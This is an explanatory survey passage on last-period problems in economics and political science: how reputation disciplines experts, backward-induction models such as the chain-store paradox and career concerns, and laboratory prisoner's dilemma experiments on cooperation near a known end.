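# Last-period problems: how experts behave when their reputation no longer has a future

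## How reputation disciplines an expert, and why a known end weakens it

A last-period problem occurs when an expert has no future dealings to protect and so loses a reason to behave well. People hire experts to do what they cannot do themselves, so they often cannot tell whether the expert did it well. Many experts still behave honestly because they want more work from the same clients or from others who will hear how the job went. An expert who is about to retire, leave office or close a business has less need for a good reputation, and may cut corners or cheat. The phrase was in print by 1990, when the journal *Public Choice* published *The last period problem in politics*, a study of whether members of the US Congress vote differently once they no longer face re-election.

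In this literature, an expert agent is someone who acts for others who cannot fully judge the quality of the work. The agent's reputation is what other people believe about its ability or honesty, based on its past conduct. Its horizon is how long it expects to be in a position where that reputation matters to it. An end-game effect is an observed change in behaviour as a known end approaches.

### Why clients cannot do the policing themselves

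Economists call a service a credence good when the seller knows better than the buyer which version the buyer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the common advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. This guards against overcharging, where the mechanic bills for a part he never changed. It is less useful against overtreatment, where he replaces a part unnecessarily, because the customer would have to recognise that the old part was sound. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether the mechanic made a proper small repair or a needless large one. The mechanic can also undertreat the car by making a cheap repair when the fault called for an expensive one.

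Some institutions each prevent one kind of fraud. A doctor who does not sell drugs does not profit from overprescribing them. The fixed charge at the start of a taxi ride gives the driver a reason to finish quickly and find another passenger.

A client who relies on reputation needs to know less and does not have to understand engines. Reputation can discipline an expert as long as bad work sometimes comes to light and people then go elsewhere. The standard economic treatment is Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), which leaves out courts to isolate the effect of the threat of losing customers. In their model, buyers discover poor quality after the purchase and tell each other at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them from the next period on. Klein and Leffler also assume that managers care about wealth and place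 no value on honesty itself, which matters a great deal once managers know when the business will end.

Reputation can restrain an expert only if bad work is sometimes discovered. In a laboratory market with 936 participants, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) found that letting sellers build a reputation made little difference. A last-period problem can arise only where reputation was restraining the expert beforehand. If an expert's conduct stays the same to the end, the expert may be honest, or nobody may ever have been able to check the work.

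### The arithmetic of staying honest

Suppose a mechanic earns 10 per period by working honestly. He could earn 30 by cheating, but only once, because others would find out and nobody would hire him again. He values next period's income at 0.9 of this period's. If he expects the business to continue indefinitely, honest work is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + ... = 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, compared with 30 for cheating, so he stays honest. Cheating would be worth more only if he valued next period's income at less than two thirds of this period's.

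Klein and Leffler derived the general condition that, for an expert to stay honest, the present value of what he would forfeit by cheating must exceed the one-time gain. What he would forfeit depends on what he could earn elsewhere. Suppose the mechanic could move to another trade after his disgrace and earn 8 a period there. Cheating would then bring him 30 plus 0.9 × 80, or 102, so he cheats, even though his honest income has not changed. Good behaviour therefore depends on clients paying the expert more than he could get elsewhere, a premium that Klein and Leffler compare to protection money. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who noticed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workmen of equal skill because people entrusted them with precious metals.

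Now suppose the mechanic knows he will close on a fixed date, but his customers keep trusting him because they do not think ahead. His best plan can be found by backward induction, which means solving the last period first and then working back through the earlier ones. In the last period, honesty brings 10 and cheating brings 30, so he cheats. One period earlier, cheating would bring 30 and nothing afterwards, while staying honest brings 10 in that period and a discounted 27 from cheating in the next, or 37 in all, so he stays honest. A period before that, staying honest is worth 10 + 0.9 × 37, or 43.3, and the figure keeps rising the further back one goes, so he is honest in every period except the last.

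The expert is honest in the next-to-last period only because he is saving his reputation to exploit in the last one. Being honest in both periods would be worth only 19 to him, less than the 30 he could get by cheating immediately. If customers anticipated the closing date and stayed away at the end, he would lose this reason for honesty, and trust could unravel in the earlier periods too.

The same reasoning applies to effort. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, modelled a manager whose output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and they pay each year's wage in advance, based on how talented they think the manager is. Working hard this year therefore raises later wages by making the manager look more talented. Economists call this incentive career concerns. If the manager works for only one year, there are no later wages to raise, so he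 has no reason to work hard.

### Four experts with an end in view

A chief executive's board, her shareholders and other firms that might hire her all judge her performance. Retirement ends the link between this year's results and her next contract. But those results may still affect her prospects after she retires. Brickley, Coles and Linck (1998) report in *What Happens to CEOs After They Retire?* that retired chief executives are more likely to sit on boards if their firms did well under them.

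For elected officials, the judges are the voters, and the end comes when another term is no longer possible. A lame duck is an official who is still in office but will not serve another term because of a legal limit, a planned retirement or a lost election. Fowler (2024), in *Term Limits*, counts 36 US states that impose legal limits on governors. Here too, a new audience can replace the old one. Carey (2010), in *The last-term problem*, argues that legislators who no longer need their constituents turn their attention to whoever controls their next job.

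Judges are a mixed case because who evaluates them depends on the court. US federal judges hold office for life and never face re-election, so they have no such pressure to lose in their final years. In states where judges must win another term, their audience is the voters or officials who grant it, and a judge's last term is the one that cannot be renewed. A retirement age often fixes the date. Some states soften the rule. Ballotpedia's *Mandatory retirement* lists an amendment that lets a judge who reaches the age limit finish the current term. A judge under such a rule can work out years ahead which term will be the last.

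The seller about to exit is the case most like the mechanic's. Buyers judge the seller by what they received and what other buyers report, and exit ends the seller's future sales. The result depends on the seller being unable to come back. Klein and Leffler had to assume that a firm that customers have abandoned cannot reopen in the same trade under a new name. A seller who can do so cheaply has little to lose in any period, not just the last.

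### Weaker incentives, different people, older people

If records show that experts do worse work in their final periods than in earlier ones, there are at least three possible explanations. One is the loss of reputational discipline, which leaves an expert with the same abilities but less reason to try.

A selection effect, a difference that arises because different people reach the last period, can easily hide a real loss of incentive. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, set out a model of governors in which this happens, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose half of all new governors are competent. An incompetent governor never produces a good result, a competent one who works hard always does, and a competent one who coasts does so 60% of the time. Voters re-elect a governor only after a good result,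 and the law allows two terms. In the first term the competent governors work hard to win the second, so 50% of governors produce good results. Everyone who reaches the second term is competent, but they all coast because they cannot run again, so they produce good results 60% of the time. If they could run for a third term, they would work hard and produce good results every time. A researcher who compared last terms with first terms would see only the rise from 50% to 60% and wrongly conclude that governors improve when they cannot be re-elected.

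Alt and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing governors in the same term, some of whom can run again and some of whom cannot. Both groups have won the same number of elections, so a difference between them points to incentives. Differences between term-limited governors in different terms point instead to selection or experience on the job.

Selection can also have the opposite effect, making a seller's approaching closure seem to cause cheating that it didn't cause. Sellers often close because they are short of money. Using data from checks on German garages, Rasch and Waibel (2015) found in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* that financial trouble and a low concern for reputation both raise a garage's incentive to overcharge. A garage that cheats in its last month may be doing so because it is short of money, and it might have cheated even with years of trade ahead.

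The other explanation is ageing or fatigue. Last periods tend to come late in life, and a tired judge may write fewer opinions whether or not he faces reappointment. Ash and MacLeod (2024), in *Mandatory Retirement for Judges Improved the Performance of US State Supreme Courts*, found that other courts cite older judges less. They also found that retirement rules improved courts by more than one would expect from the change in judges' ages. They attribute part of the difference to selective departures, so both age and selection affected the same courts. The effects of term limits are easier to separate from ageing than those of retirement ages, because a governor can reach a term limit at 45 or at 70.

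Effort can also decline with time in the job, even when no end is in sight. In Holmstrom's model, this happens because employers gradually learn how able the manager is, so one more good year does little to change their minds. Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard*, find a similar pattern through a different mechanism. When voters reward good work in the best way available to them, first-term politicians are among the hardest-working and also among the most likely to lose their seats. A drop in effort between the first term and the last might therefore have begun long before the end was near.

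### What experts do when nobody will judge them again

Even a clean measurement of the incentive effect leaves open whether the change is for the worse. Klein and Leffler's managers cheat at the end because they have no other motive in the model. The mechanic might also have intrinsic motivation, meaning that he cares about doing the work well apart from any later reward or penalty. If honest work is worth more than 20 to him for its own sake, he turns down the 30 in his last period as well. His customers can tell him apart from a mechanic who is biding his time only in the last period, because both do honest work every day until then.

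Reputation can also push an honest expert into bad work. If an engine needs replacing but the customer expects a tune-up and will take any larger bill for fraud, a mechanic with a reputation to protect may just do the tune-up. A mechanic who is closing for good on Friday can tell the customer the truth, because being thought a fraud will no longer hurt the business. In politics, the first mechanic's behaviour is called pandering, which means choosing what the audience believes is right over what the expert knows is right.

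*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) puts restraint and pandering into one model. An official chooses between two actions and knows which is better for the public, while voters know only which is more likely to be better. Some officials are congruent, meaning they want what informed voters would want, and the rest want the opposite. Suppose the popular action is right 60% of the time and 80% of officials are congruent. Officials who care more about another term than about today's decision take the popular action whatever their own view, and are right 60% of the time. In their final period, all officials follow their own preferences, and the public gets the right decision 80% of the time. The end of accountability therefore improves decisions in this example, but if the two percentages were swapped, it would make them worse by the same amount.

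All of this assumes that voters do not learn before the election whether the decision was good. Maskin and Tirole show that if voters are likely enough to learn this, an official who is keen to stay in office makes the right choice in the first period whether or not she is congruent. Re-election pressure then does only good, and the share of right choices falls from 100% to 80% in the final period. The value of the pressure therefore depends on whether the audience can check results or has to judge by appearances. One of Fowler's examples of the second case is a politician who pays for conspicuous airport security screening and neglects intelligence work that nobody sees.

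Smart and Sturm (2008), in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, argue that a known end also changes behaviour in the years before it. In their model, patient politicians who can run for re-election indefinitely always choose the safe, expected policy, even if they are public-spirited and know it is wrong. A two-term limit lets them follow their own judgement in the second term. It also makes them more willing to do so in the first, because a second term is worth less to them than an endless career. Voters then learn more about the politicians they have elected. Smart and Sturm add that this freedom to follow one's own judgement is "less benign" in a politician with biased preferences.

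Officials who no longer need to please voters might turn to the long-term problems that re-election campaigns crowd out, but Fowler suggests they might also just do less work. Pandering takes effort, and some officials who stop pandering won't put that effort into other work.

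## Formal models of the final period

The mechanic who closes on a known date stayed honest until his last period only because his customers did not think ahead. Suppose they do think ahead, and know both the date and that he earns 10 from honest work and 30 from cheating. They expect him to cheat in the last period, so they don't hire him for it. The next-to-last period is then the last one in which he could have work. He has no later business to protect, so he would cheat in that period too, and customers who foresee this don't hire him then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the opening day. Nobody ever hires him, although he and his customers would have gained from years of honest work.

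### The chain-store paradox

The classic version of this argument is the chain-store paradox, which the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) describes the set-up. A chain has a branch in each of 20 towns, and one town at a time, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the competitor earns 1 by using his money elsewhere. If he enters and the chain shares the market, each earns 2. If he enters and the chain starts a price war, both earn nothing.

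The chain would like a reputation for fighting price wars. But in the twentieth town it has no later competitors to deter, so it would share the market, and the competitor, foreseeing this, enters. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, so the chain shares that market too. By backward induction, the same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter and the chain earns 40 in total.

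Few people would play this way. If the chain fought the first seven competitors and the next nine were deterred, it would already have 45, with four towns still to come. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, quote Selten as admitting that he would fight in the chain's place. He had found that mathematically trained people accepted the induction argument but refused to act on it.

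Trockel asks what the eighth competitor should do after watching seven price wars that, according to the theory, should never have happened. The competitor can keep trusting the theory and risk being the eighth victim, or he can base his decision on what he has seen. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, had proposed that players assign probabilities to each other's later moves. A competitor who thinks a price war likely enough will stay out, even if he cannot explain why the chain would start one.

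Kaneko and Ishikawa look for the explanation in the limits of human judgement. They study the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue while the sums at stake grow. In a version with 100 moves, backward induction leads the first player to stop at once, so each player gets 2, although each would get 202 if they continued to the end. The induction starts from the final move, where stopping pays 203 and continuing pays 202. Kaneko and Ishikawa suppose that some people cannot compare payoffs that finely, and that people who see no clear difference keep doing what they did before. Under certain conditions on how finely the players can judge, their theory implies that the players either stop immediately or continue until the last move or the one before it.

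### An end that nobody can date

The induction starts from a last period. Suppose instead that the mechanic's business continues after each period with probability q, and that customers never return to a cheat. Honest work is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9q) to him, which exceeds the 30 he could get by cheating when q is above about 0.74. The uncertainty affects him just as impatience would, because he discounts next period's income both for the delay and for the chance that it never comes.

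When q is 0.74, the business lasts just under four periods on average. Customers can trust a mechanic who will probably be gone within a few periods, while a mechanic who is certain to trade for exactly twenty periods gets no work. A random end makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it. If customers expect cheating, they stay away, and a mechanic who expects no repeat business has no reason to be honest with the occasional customer who comes in.

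A random end date also does not help if everyone knows the latest it could be. Suppose illness might force the mechanic to close in any year, but the law will make him stop at 70. He would cheat in the last year before 70, so customers will not hire him then. That leaves him no reason to be honest the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. A sharp fall in the chance of continuing has the same effect. If q is 0.9 until he turns 65 and 0.5 afterwards, he would cheat any customer he had after 65, so customers stop coming at 65 and that becomes the known end. Many real careers have a fixed outer limit, such as a retirement age or a term limit.

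In theory, behavior depends on whether the final date is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This is usually studied with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the players repeat the game a known number of times, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Two players may each have a very good idea of when the game will end and still cooperate, because neither can be sure what the other believes.

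### An expert who might be honest

The unravelling argument also assumes that clients are certain the expert cares only about money. In 1982 several economists dropped this assumption and found that a little doubt about the expert's character can keep him honest for most of a long relationship.

Suppose a client gains 5 from honest work and loses 10 if the mechanic cheats. If the chance of honest work is h, the client expects to gain 5h − 10(1 − h), so hiring makes sense only if h is at least 2/3. Half of all mechanics always work honestly. The other half are opportunists, who earn 10 from honest work and 30 from cheating, as before. Clients cannot tell the two types apart. If there were only one period, every opportunist would cheat, so the chance of honest work would be 1/2 and no client would hire.

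With two periods, opportunists still cheat in the second, so the client rehires only if the mechanic is at least 2/3 likely to be the honest kind. Opportunists cannot all behave well in period one, because the client would then learn nothing from good conduct. The probability that the mechanic is honest would stay at 1/2, the client would not rehire, and opportunists would have no reason to behave well. They cannot all cheat in period one either, because a clean record would then prove honesty and the client would certainly rehire. An opportunist who behaved well would earn 10 now and a discounted 27 later, which is more than the 30 from cheating in period one.

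The solution lies in between. If an opportunist behaves well in period one with probability x, the chance that a mechanic with a clean record is the honest kind is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5x). When x is 1/2, this equals 2/3 and the client is indifferent between rehiring and staying away, so is willing to rehire only some of the time. For the opportunist to be indifferent too, the probability r of rehiring must satisfy 10 + 0.9 × 30r = 30, which gives about 0.74. This matches the threshold for a random end because in both cases the mechanic gives up 20 now for a chance at something worth 30 next period. No one has to randomize deliberately, since opportunists might differ slightly in how much they need the money, with the needier half giving in at once.

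The client is now willing to hire in period one. The chance of honest work in that period is 75%, because 50% of mechanics are always honest and another 25% are opportunists who choose to work honestly then. The client has this trust only because there is a second period.

Good conduct in earlier periods is nevertheless weak evidence about conduct in the last one. Out of 100 mechanics, 25 cheat in period one and 75 finish it with a clean record. Of those 75, 25 are opportunists who will cheat in period two, the last period, if they get the chance. A client who hires a mechanic with a clean record in period two has a 33% chance of being cheated, compared with 25% for a client who hired an unknown mechanic in period one. Clients can now avoid the half of the opportunists who have already cheated, but the other half no longer have a reason to hold back.

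In a longer relationship, early good conduct can be no evidence of honesty. When the same calculation is extended to n periods, clients will hire at the start if the share of honest mechanics is at least (2/3)^n, which is less than 2% for ten periods. If 2% of mechanics are honest and the relationship lasts 100 periods, no opportunist cheats in the first 90, so after 90 periods of perfect service the chance that a client's mechanic is honest is still only 2%. Opportunists cheat only in the last ten periods, and one who still has a client in the final period always cheats then.

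Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, applied this reasoning to the chain store. In their model, competitors think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. In one example that chance is 10%, and a competitor gains as much from a shared market as he loses in a price war. No competitor then enters until only three towns remain, because even a chain that dislikes price wars would fight to hide its dislike. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, similarly concluded that a price war against an early competitor can pay for itself by deterring later ones. The hiring version has the same structure as the lending game that Camerer and Weigelt later tested in the laboratory in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*.

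Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, extended the idea to games where both sides can cheat. One player suspects that the other might be playing tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. The strength of this suspicion then limits the number of rounds in which anyone defects, however long the game is. Suppose each player gets 1 a round for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 and the victim loses 1. With a 10% suspicion, and leaving aside outcomes that both players could improve on, their formula confines defection to the last 73 rounds, whether the game has 100 rounds or a million. Kreps and colleagues add that the limit is loose, so cooperation may break down much later.

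Cooperation can survive even when one player knows that the suspicion about the opponent is false. If the opponent is unsure whether the player knows this, the opponent keeps acting as if the suspicion were true, and the player gains by seeming to believe it.

Not every kind of doubt has this effect. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who suspect each other of simply enjoying mutual cooperation. Mutual suspicion of this kind makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If everyone knows that one player has no such taste, both defect from the start. A client who hires a mechanic does not need this mutual reassurance, because only the mechanic can cheat.

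### Effort when employers are still learning

Unlike the mechanic, who knows whether he is an opportunist, the manager in Holmstrom's career-concerns model knows no more about his own talent than his employers do. Holmstrom analyzes how hard the manager works to influence what they learn about it from his output.

Economists describe how much is known about a quantity by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. Let h₁ be the precision of employers' initial beliefs about talent and hₑ the precision of each year's output as a signal of it. By the start of year s, employers have seen s − 1 years of output, and the precision of their beliefs has risen to hₛ = h₁ + (s − 1)hₑ. One extra unit of output in any earlier year raises the wage in year s by hₑ/hₛ. The manager works until the cost of a little more effort in year t equals the total of these later gains, each discounted by a factor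 β for every year of delay:

marginal cost of effort in year t = sum of βˢ⁻ᵗ × hₑ/hₛ over all later years s

Holmstrom's manager never retires, so the sum has no last term. Suppose instead that the manager is known to retire after three years. Let both precisions be 1, let β be 0.9, and let the cost of effort a be a²/2, so that its marginal cost is a. An extra unit of output in the first year raises the second year's wage by 1/2 and the third year's by 1/3, so the manager's effort is 0.9/2 + 0.81/3 = 0.72. In the second year, effort can raise only the third year's wage, so it falls to 0.9/3 = 0.30. In the third year it is 0. The efficient level is 1 in every year, because each unit of effort adds one unit of output.

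Part of this fall comes from employers' learning and would happen even without retirement. With the same numbers but an endless career, effort in the first three years would be 1.56, 1.23 and 1.04. Learning alone cuts effort by about a third between year one and year three, and the known end of the career accounts for the fall to zero. With an endless career, the young manager works harder than is efficient because so much of his future pay depends on early impressions.

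Employers can correctly predict how hard a manager will try in a given year, and they subtract the effect of that effort from his output before judging his talent. He has to make the effort anyway, because employers would mistake a lazy year for a lack of talent. They also know that he will not try in his final year and pay him only for his expected talent, so the loss in that year is the work he doesn't do. The economists Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy studied whether firms make up for the missing effort by tying pay more closely to results as retirement nears.

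Effort can rise before it falls, even when the end of a career is known. *Career concerns with exponential learning* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2017) models workers, such as researchers or junior lawyers, who make their names with a single breakthrough that only a talented person can achieve. Early in such a career, workers hold back because employers who expect them to try hard later will pay them well later even if no breakthrough has come, so success is less urgent. Effort eventually falls because the reward for a breakthrough is a higher wage for the rest of the career, which shrinks as the remaining time runs out.

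### When the end is a renewal date

*Building Reputation for Contract Renewal* (Iossa and Rey, 2012) begins with the staff canteen of an Italian economics department. In early 2006, a private caterer with a five-year contract was serving overcooked pasta there. In November, a month before the contract was due to expire, the pasta began to arrive al dente. The university renewed the contract, and by the end of January the food was as bad as before. Iossa and Rey cite similar patterns elsewhere. Stiroh found that professional basketball players did better in the year before signing a multi-year contract and worse afterwards, and British train operators invested more in rolling stock towards the end of their franchises.

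In one model, an agent works for two periods under a contract, and clients then compete to hire the agent for a third. The agent's productivity is either high or low and stays the same from one period to the next with a fixed probability, say 80%. A low-productivity agent can invest to perform well anyway, which also raises the chance of high productivity in the next period from 20% to 80%. Suppose high performance is worth 10 more than low performance, the discount factor is 0.9 and the investment costs 4.

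In the second period, investing raises the agent's expected value to the next client by 60% of 10, or 5.4 after discounting. This exceeds the cost of 4, so the agent invests. In the first period, investing would not affect the next contract, because an agent whose productivity turned out low could still invest in the second period. It would only raise the chance of avoiding that later cost by 60 percentage points, which is worth 2.16 after discounting, so the agent waits. On average, half of agents perform well in the first period, all do in the second, and 80% do in the third, when nobody invests because no further contract is in prospect.

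Changing when reputation is rewarded reverses Holmstrom's result. His manager gets a new wage every year, so earlier work affects more of his wages. The caterer's reputation matters only on the day the university decides about renewal. In the three-year example, this change alone turns the decline into a rise. If the manager's wage for the first two years is fixed in advance and employers revise it only before the third, effort rises from 0.27 to 0.30 before dropping to 0.

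| Manager's effort | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless career, new wage every year | 1.56 | 1.23 | 1.04 |
| Career ends after year 3, new wage every year | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Career ends after year 3, new wage only before year 3 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0 |

The rise in the last row is small because talent in this example never changes. A good first year therefore counts for as much as a good second one, and the first-year incentive is weaker only because the reward is further away. In Iossa and Rey's model, productivity drifts, so recent performance predicts the future better than older performance, and the incentive to leave good work until late is stronger. The models make the same prediction for a period with nothing after it. A contract's final year is such a period only if the agent does not want, or cannot get, another contract.

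### Gambling to keep the job

An upcoming decision on whether to keep a manager can also distort how much risk the manager takes. Berck and Lipow (1999), in *Managerial Reputation and the "Endgame"*, compare this with the last minutes of a basketball game, when the leading team slows the play down and the trailing team tries desperate three-point shots. Their "endgame" is the period before such a decision, so it differs from the last-period problem, in which no further decision is coming.

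In one model, an owner hires a manager without knowing whether he is good or bad, observes one period's result, and decides whether to keep him for a second. The manager's pay is fixed, so in the first period he cares only about keeping the job. He secretly chooses how risky the firm's strategy is. Extra risk raises the average result up to a point, then lowers it. If σ is the standard deviation of the result, a good manager's average is 2σ − σ² and a bad manager's is σ − σ². The owner would want a good manager to choose σ = 1 and a bad one to choose σ = 0.5.

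In equilibrium the owner keeps any manager whose result reaches 9/16, and both kinds choose a σ of 0.75. That is too little risk for the good manager, who is on course to pass the mark, and too much for the bad one, who is on course to miss it and is more likely to pass if his results vary widely. The good manager keeps his job 69% of the time and the bad one 31%. Berck and Lipow illustrate the bad manager's excessive risk-taking with a trader at Chile's national copper company, who lost a few million dollars through a mistaken order. He gambled to win the money back before anyone noticed, and had lost $200 million by the time of his arrest.

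Bad managers gamble more when good managers become more capable. If good managers' average result rises to 3σ − σ², the owner raises the standard, and bad managers respond by raising σ to 1, which lowers their own average result from 3/16 to zero. If good managers are rare enough, the owner ends up worse off than before the good managers improved.

For simplicity, Berck and Lipow assume that a manager in the second period, who has no job left to save, does what is best for the owner. Both kinds of manager then choose the right level of risk, and their average results rise to 1 and 1/4. Holmstrom's manager, by contrast, stops trying in his last year. The models differ because effort is a burden to the manager, while a sensible level of risk is no harder for him to choose than a foolish one. Without a reputation to protect, he has no reason to make the effort or to gamble.

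## Laboratory games with human players

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses which round is last and announces it in advance. The same people play the first and last rounds, only minutes apart, so neither selection nor ageing can explain a change in their behaviour.

Most of these experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which backward induction leads players to defect in every round if they know which is the last. In one version, two anonymous players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 75 points, and if both defect, each earns 45. If only one defects, the defector earns 100 and the cooperator earns 10.

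### A known end compared with a random one

Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, used these payoffs and a similar set in an experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some pairs played games of exactly four rounds. In other games, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round, and play continued with a probability of three quarters, which also gives four rounds on average. Only the players in the fixed-length games knew in advance which round would be the last.

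In the first round, players cooperated 35% of the time when they knew which round would be the last and 46% when a die roll decided it. In the fourth round, which the first group knew was the last, the rates were 11% and 35%. Tiredness can't explain this gap, because both groups had already played three rounds. In single-round games, players cooperated about 10% of the time, so on average they cooperated with a partner in a known last round about as often as with a stranger. That average includes pairs in which someone had already defected, so three rounds of mutual cooperation may still have made players more likely to cooperate in the last.

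The difference grew with practice. In the four-round games, cooperation fell from 32% of all choices in the first game to 21% in the tenth, while in the games with the die it rose from 40% to 46%.

Players also responded to how much the future was worth. If the game continues with a probability of one half and the payoffs are those above, a player who always cooperates with a cooperative partner can expect 75/(1 − 0.5) = 150 points. Defecting at once brings 100 points, followed by an expected 45 from mutual defection, for a total of 145, so cooperation can last. In Dal Bó's other version, mutual cooperation gave 65 points and mutual defection 35. Cooperating is then worth 130 points and defecting 135, so cooperation cannot last. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds in the first version and 3% in the second, so a random end did not guarantee trust even when the payoffs favoured cooperation.

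### How defection creeps forward

People first learn to cooperate, and only later learn to defect near the end. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986), 35 German economics and business students played 25 games of ten rounds each, changing partners between games. They sat in separate rooms, gave their decisions over an intercom and wrote down their reasons. Mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs a round, and mutual defection paid 10. If only one player defected, that player earned 145 and the other lost 50.

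In the first five games, only 18% of pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then, once either player defected, kept defecting to the end. In the last five games, 96% did. The round in which students planned to defect also became earlier, falling from an average of 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth. Each student played only against the same five others, although students believed the pool was larger, and the groups came to differ. By the last game, the average had fallen to 5.5 in one group but was still 9.0 in another.

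Selten and Stoecker attribute the drift to trial and error. A student whose partner defected first may plan to defect one round earlier next time. If both defected in the same round, the student may also plan to defect earlier, though this is less likely. A student who defected first cannot tell how long the partner would have gone on cooperating, and may decide to wait a round longer. Only 21 of 585 decisions to change or keep a plan contradicted these rules.

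Selten and Stoecker doubted that a taste for cooperation could explain the pattern, since those who defected near the end evidently preferred the money. They also objected to the theory that players cooperate to build a reputation, because it predicts the same pattern in beginners, who did not show it. Three students did cooperate to the last round unless their partner defected first, and wrote that this was their policy. The experiment ended too early to show whether cooperation would eventually have disappeared.

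Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, seemed to find the opposite trend. Their players also played ten-round games, and over 20 games the first defection came later, moving on average from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last. First-round cooperation rose from 36% to 86%, while last-round cooperation fell from 14% to zero.

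Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reconciled the two results by reanalysing data from five earlier experiments and running a new one at New York University. Beginners switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they learn to cooperate until a chosen round, as long as their partner does too, and to defect from then on. This makes the early rounds more cooperative. But among pairs who both cooperate in the first round, the first defection comes earlier as players gain experience. In the most cooperative version of the new experiment, the most common round for the first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. An average over all pairs can therefore rise or fall, depending on which kind of learning is faster.

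Embrey and colleagues describe a later experiment by Kagel and McGee that suggests how people reason when they start defecting earlier. Teams of two played in place of individuals and discussed each move. They tried to guess when their opponents would defect and to defect one round sooner, without considering that the opponents might be reasoning the same way. They took one step of backward induction at a time, whereas the theory assumes that players complete every step before the game begins.

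### Why longer games are more cooperative

A common explanation for cooperation in long games is that people cannot reason backward through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this against the simpler explanation that a longer game increases the possible gain from cooperating without increasing the risk. It offers more rounds of mutual cooperation, but a player who cooperates until betrayed can still be betrayed only once.

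They measured this trade-off by asking how confident a player must be in the partner before cooperating until betrayed does as well as always defecting. Count each round of mutual cooperation as worth 1 and each round of mutual defection as 0. Let g be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, l the loss from being the victim, and H the number of rounds. If p is the chance that the partner also cooperates until betrayed, the two plans are equally good when pH − (1 − p)l = p(1 + g), which gives

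p = l / (H − 1 + l − g)

Their experiment combined two sets of payoffs with games of four or eight rounds. With the harder payoffs, where a player gains more from betrayal and the victim loses more, p is 100% for four rounds and 41% for eight. With the easier payoffs, it is 41% for four rounds and 19% for eight. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the hard eight-round game and the easy four-round game, which have the same p. If the number of reasoning steps mattered in itself, players should have cooperated more in the eight-round game.

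The table gives cooperation rates for players with some practice. It includes three experiments from the reanalysis, by Bereby-Meyer and Roth, by Friedman and Oprea, and by Cooper and three co-authors. The rates come from the last game in each of the earlier experiments, from games 4 to 10 for Dal Bó, and from games 16 to 30 for Embrey and colleagues.

| Experiment | Rounds per game | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
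|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Miller | 10 | 86% | 0% |
| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 10 | 93% | 7% |
| Cooper and co-authors | 10 | 67% | 27% |
| Friedman and Oprea, least tempting payoffs | 8 | 87% | 23% |
| Friedman and Oprea, other payoffs | 8 | 63–73% | 3% |
| Embrey and colleagues, easy payoffs | 8 | 88% | 3% |
| Embrey and colleagues, hard payoffs | 8 | 57% | 4% |
| Embrey and colleagues, easy payoffs | 4 | 45% | 4% |
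| Embrey and colleagues, hard payoffs | 4 | 20% | 3% |
| Dal Bó, known end | 4 | 35% | 11% |

The cooperation rate in the last round is usually below 10%. Cooper's players cooperated the most at the end, but they had played only one game before. Backward induction predicts behavior in earlier rounds much less accurately. In the easy eight-round game, even after 25 games, cooperation held up until the fourth or fifth round, then fell sharply.

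Embrey and colleagues simulated 1,000 games using a model of how each player learned. First-round cooperation soon fell below 10% in three of the four versions of the game. In the fourth, the easy eight-round game, cooperation was still falling slowly after 1,000 games but had not disappeared from the early rounds.

Mao and three co-authors had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games online over 20 consecutive weekdays. At first, players began defecting in earlier rounds, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players never defected first, even when this cost them a good deal of money.

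### Reputation or good character

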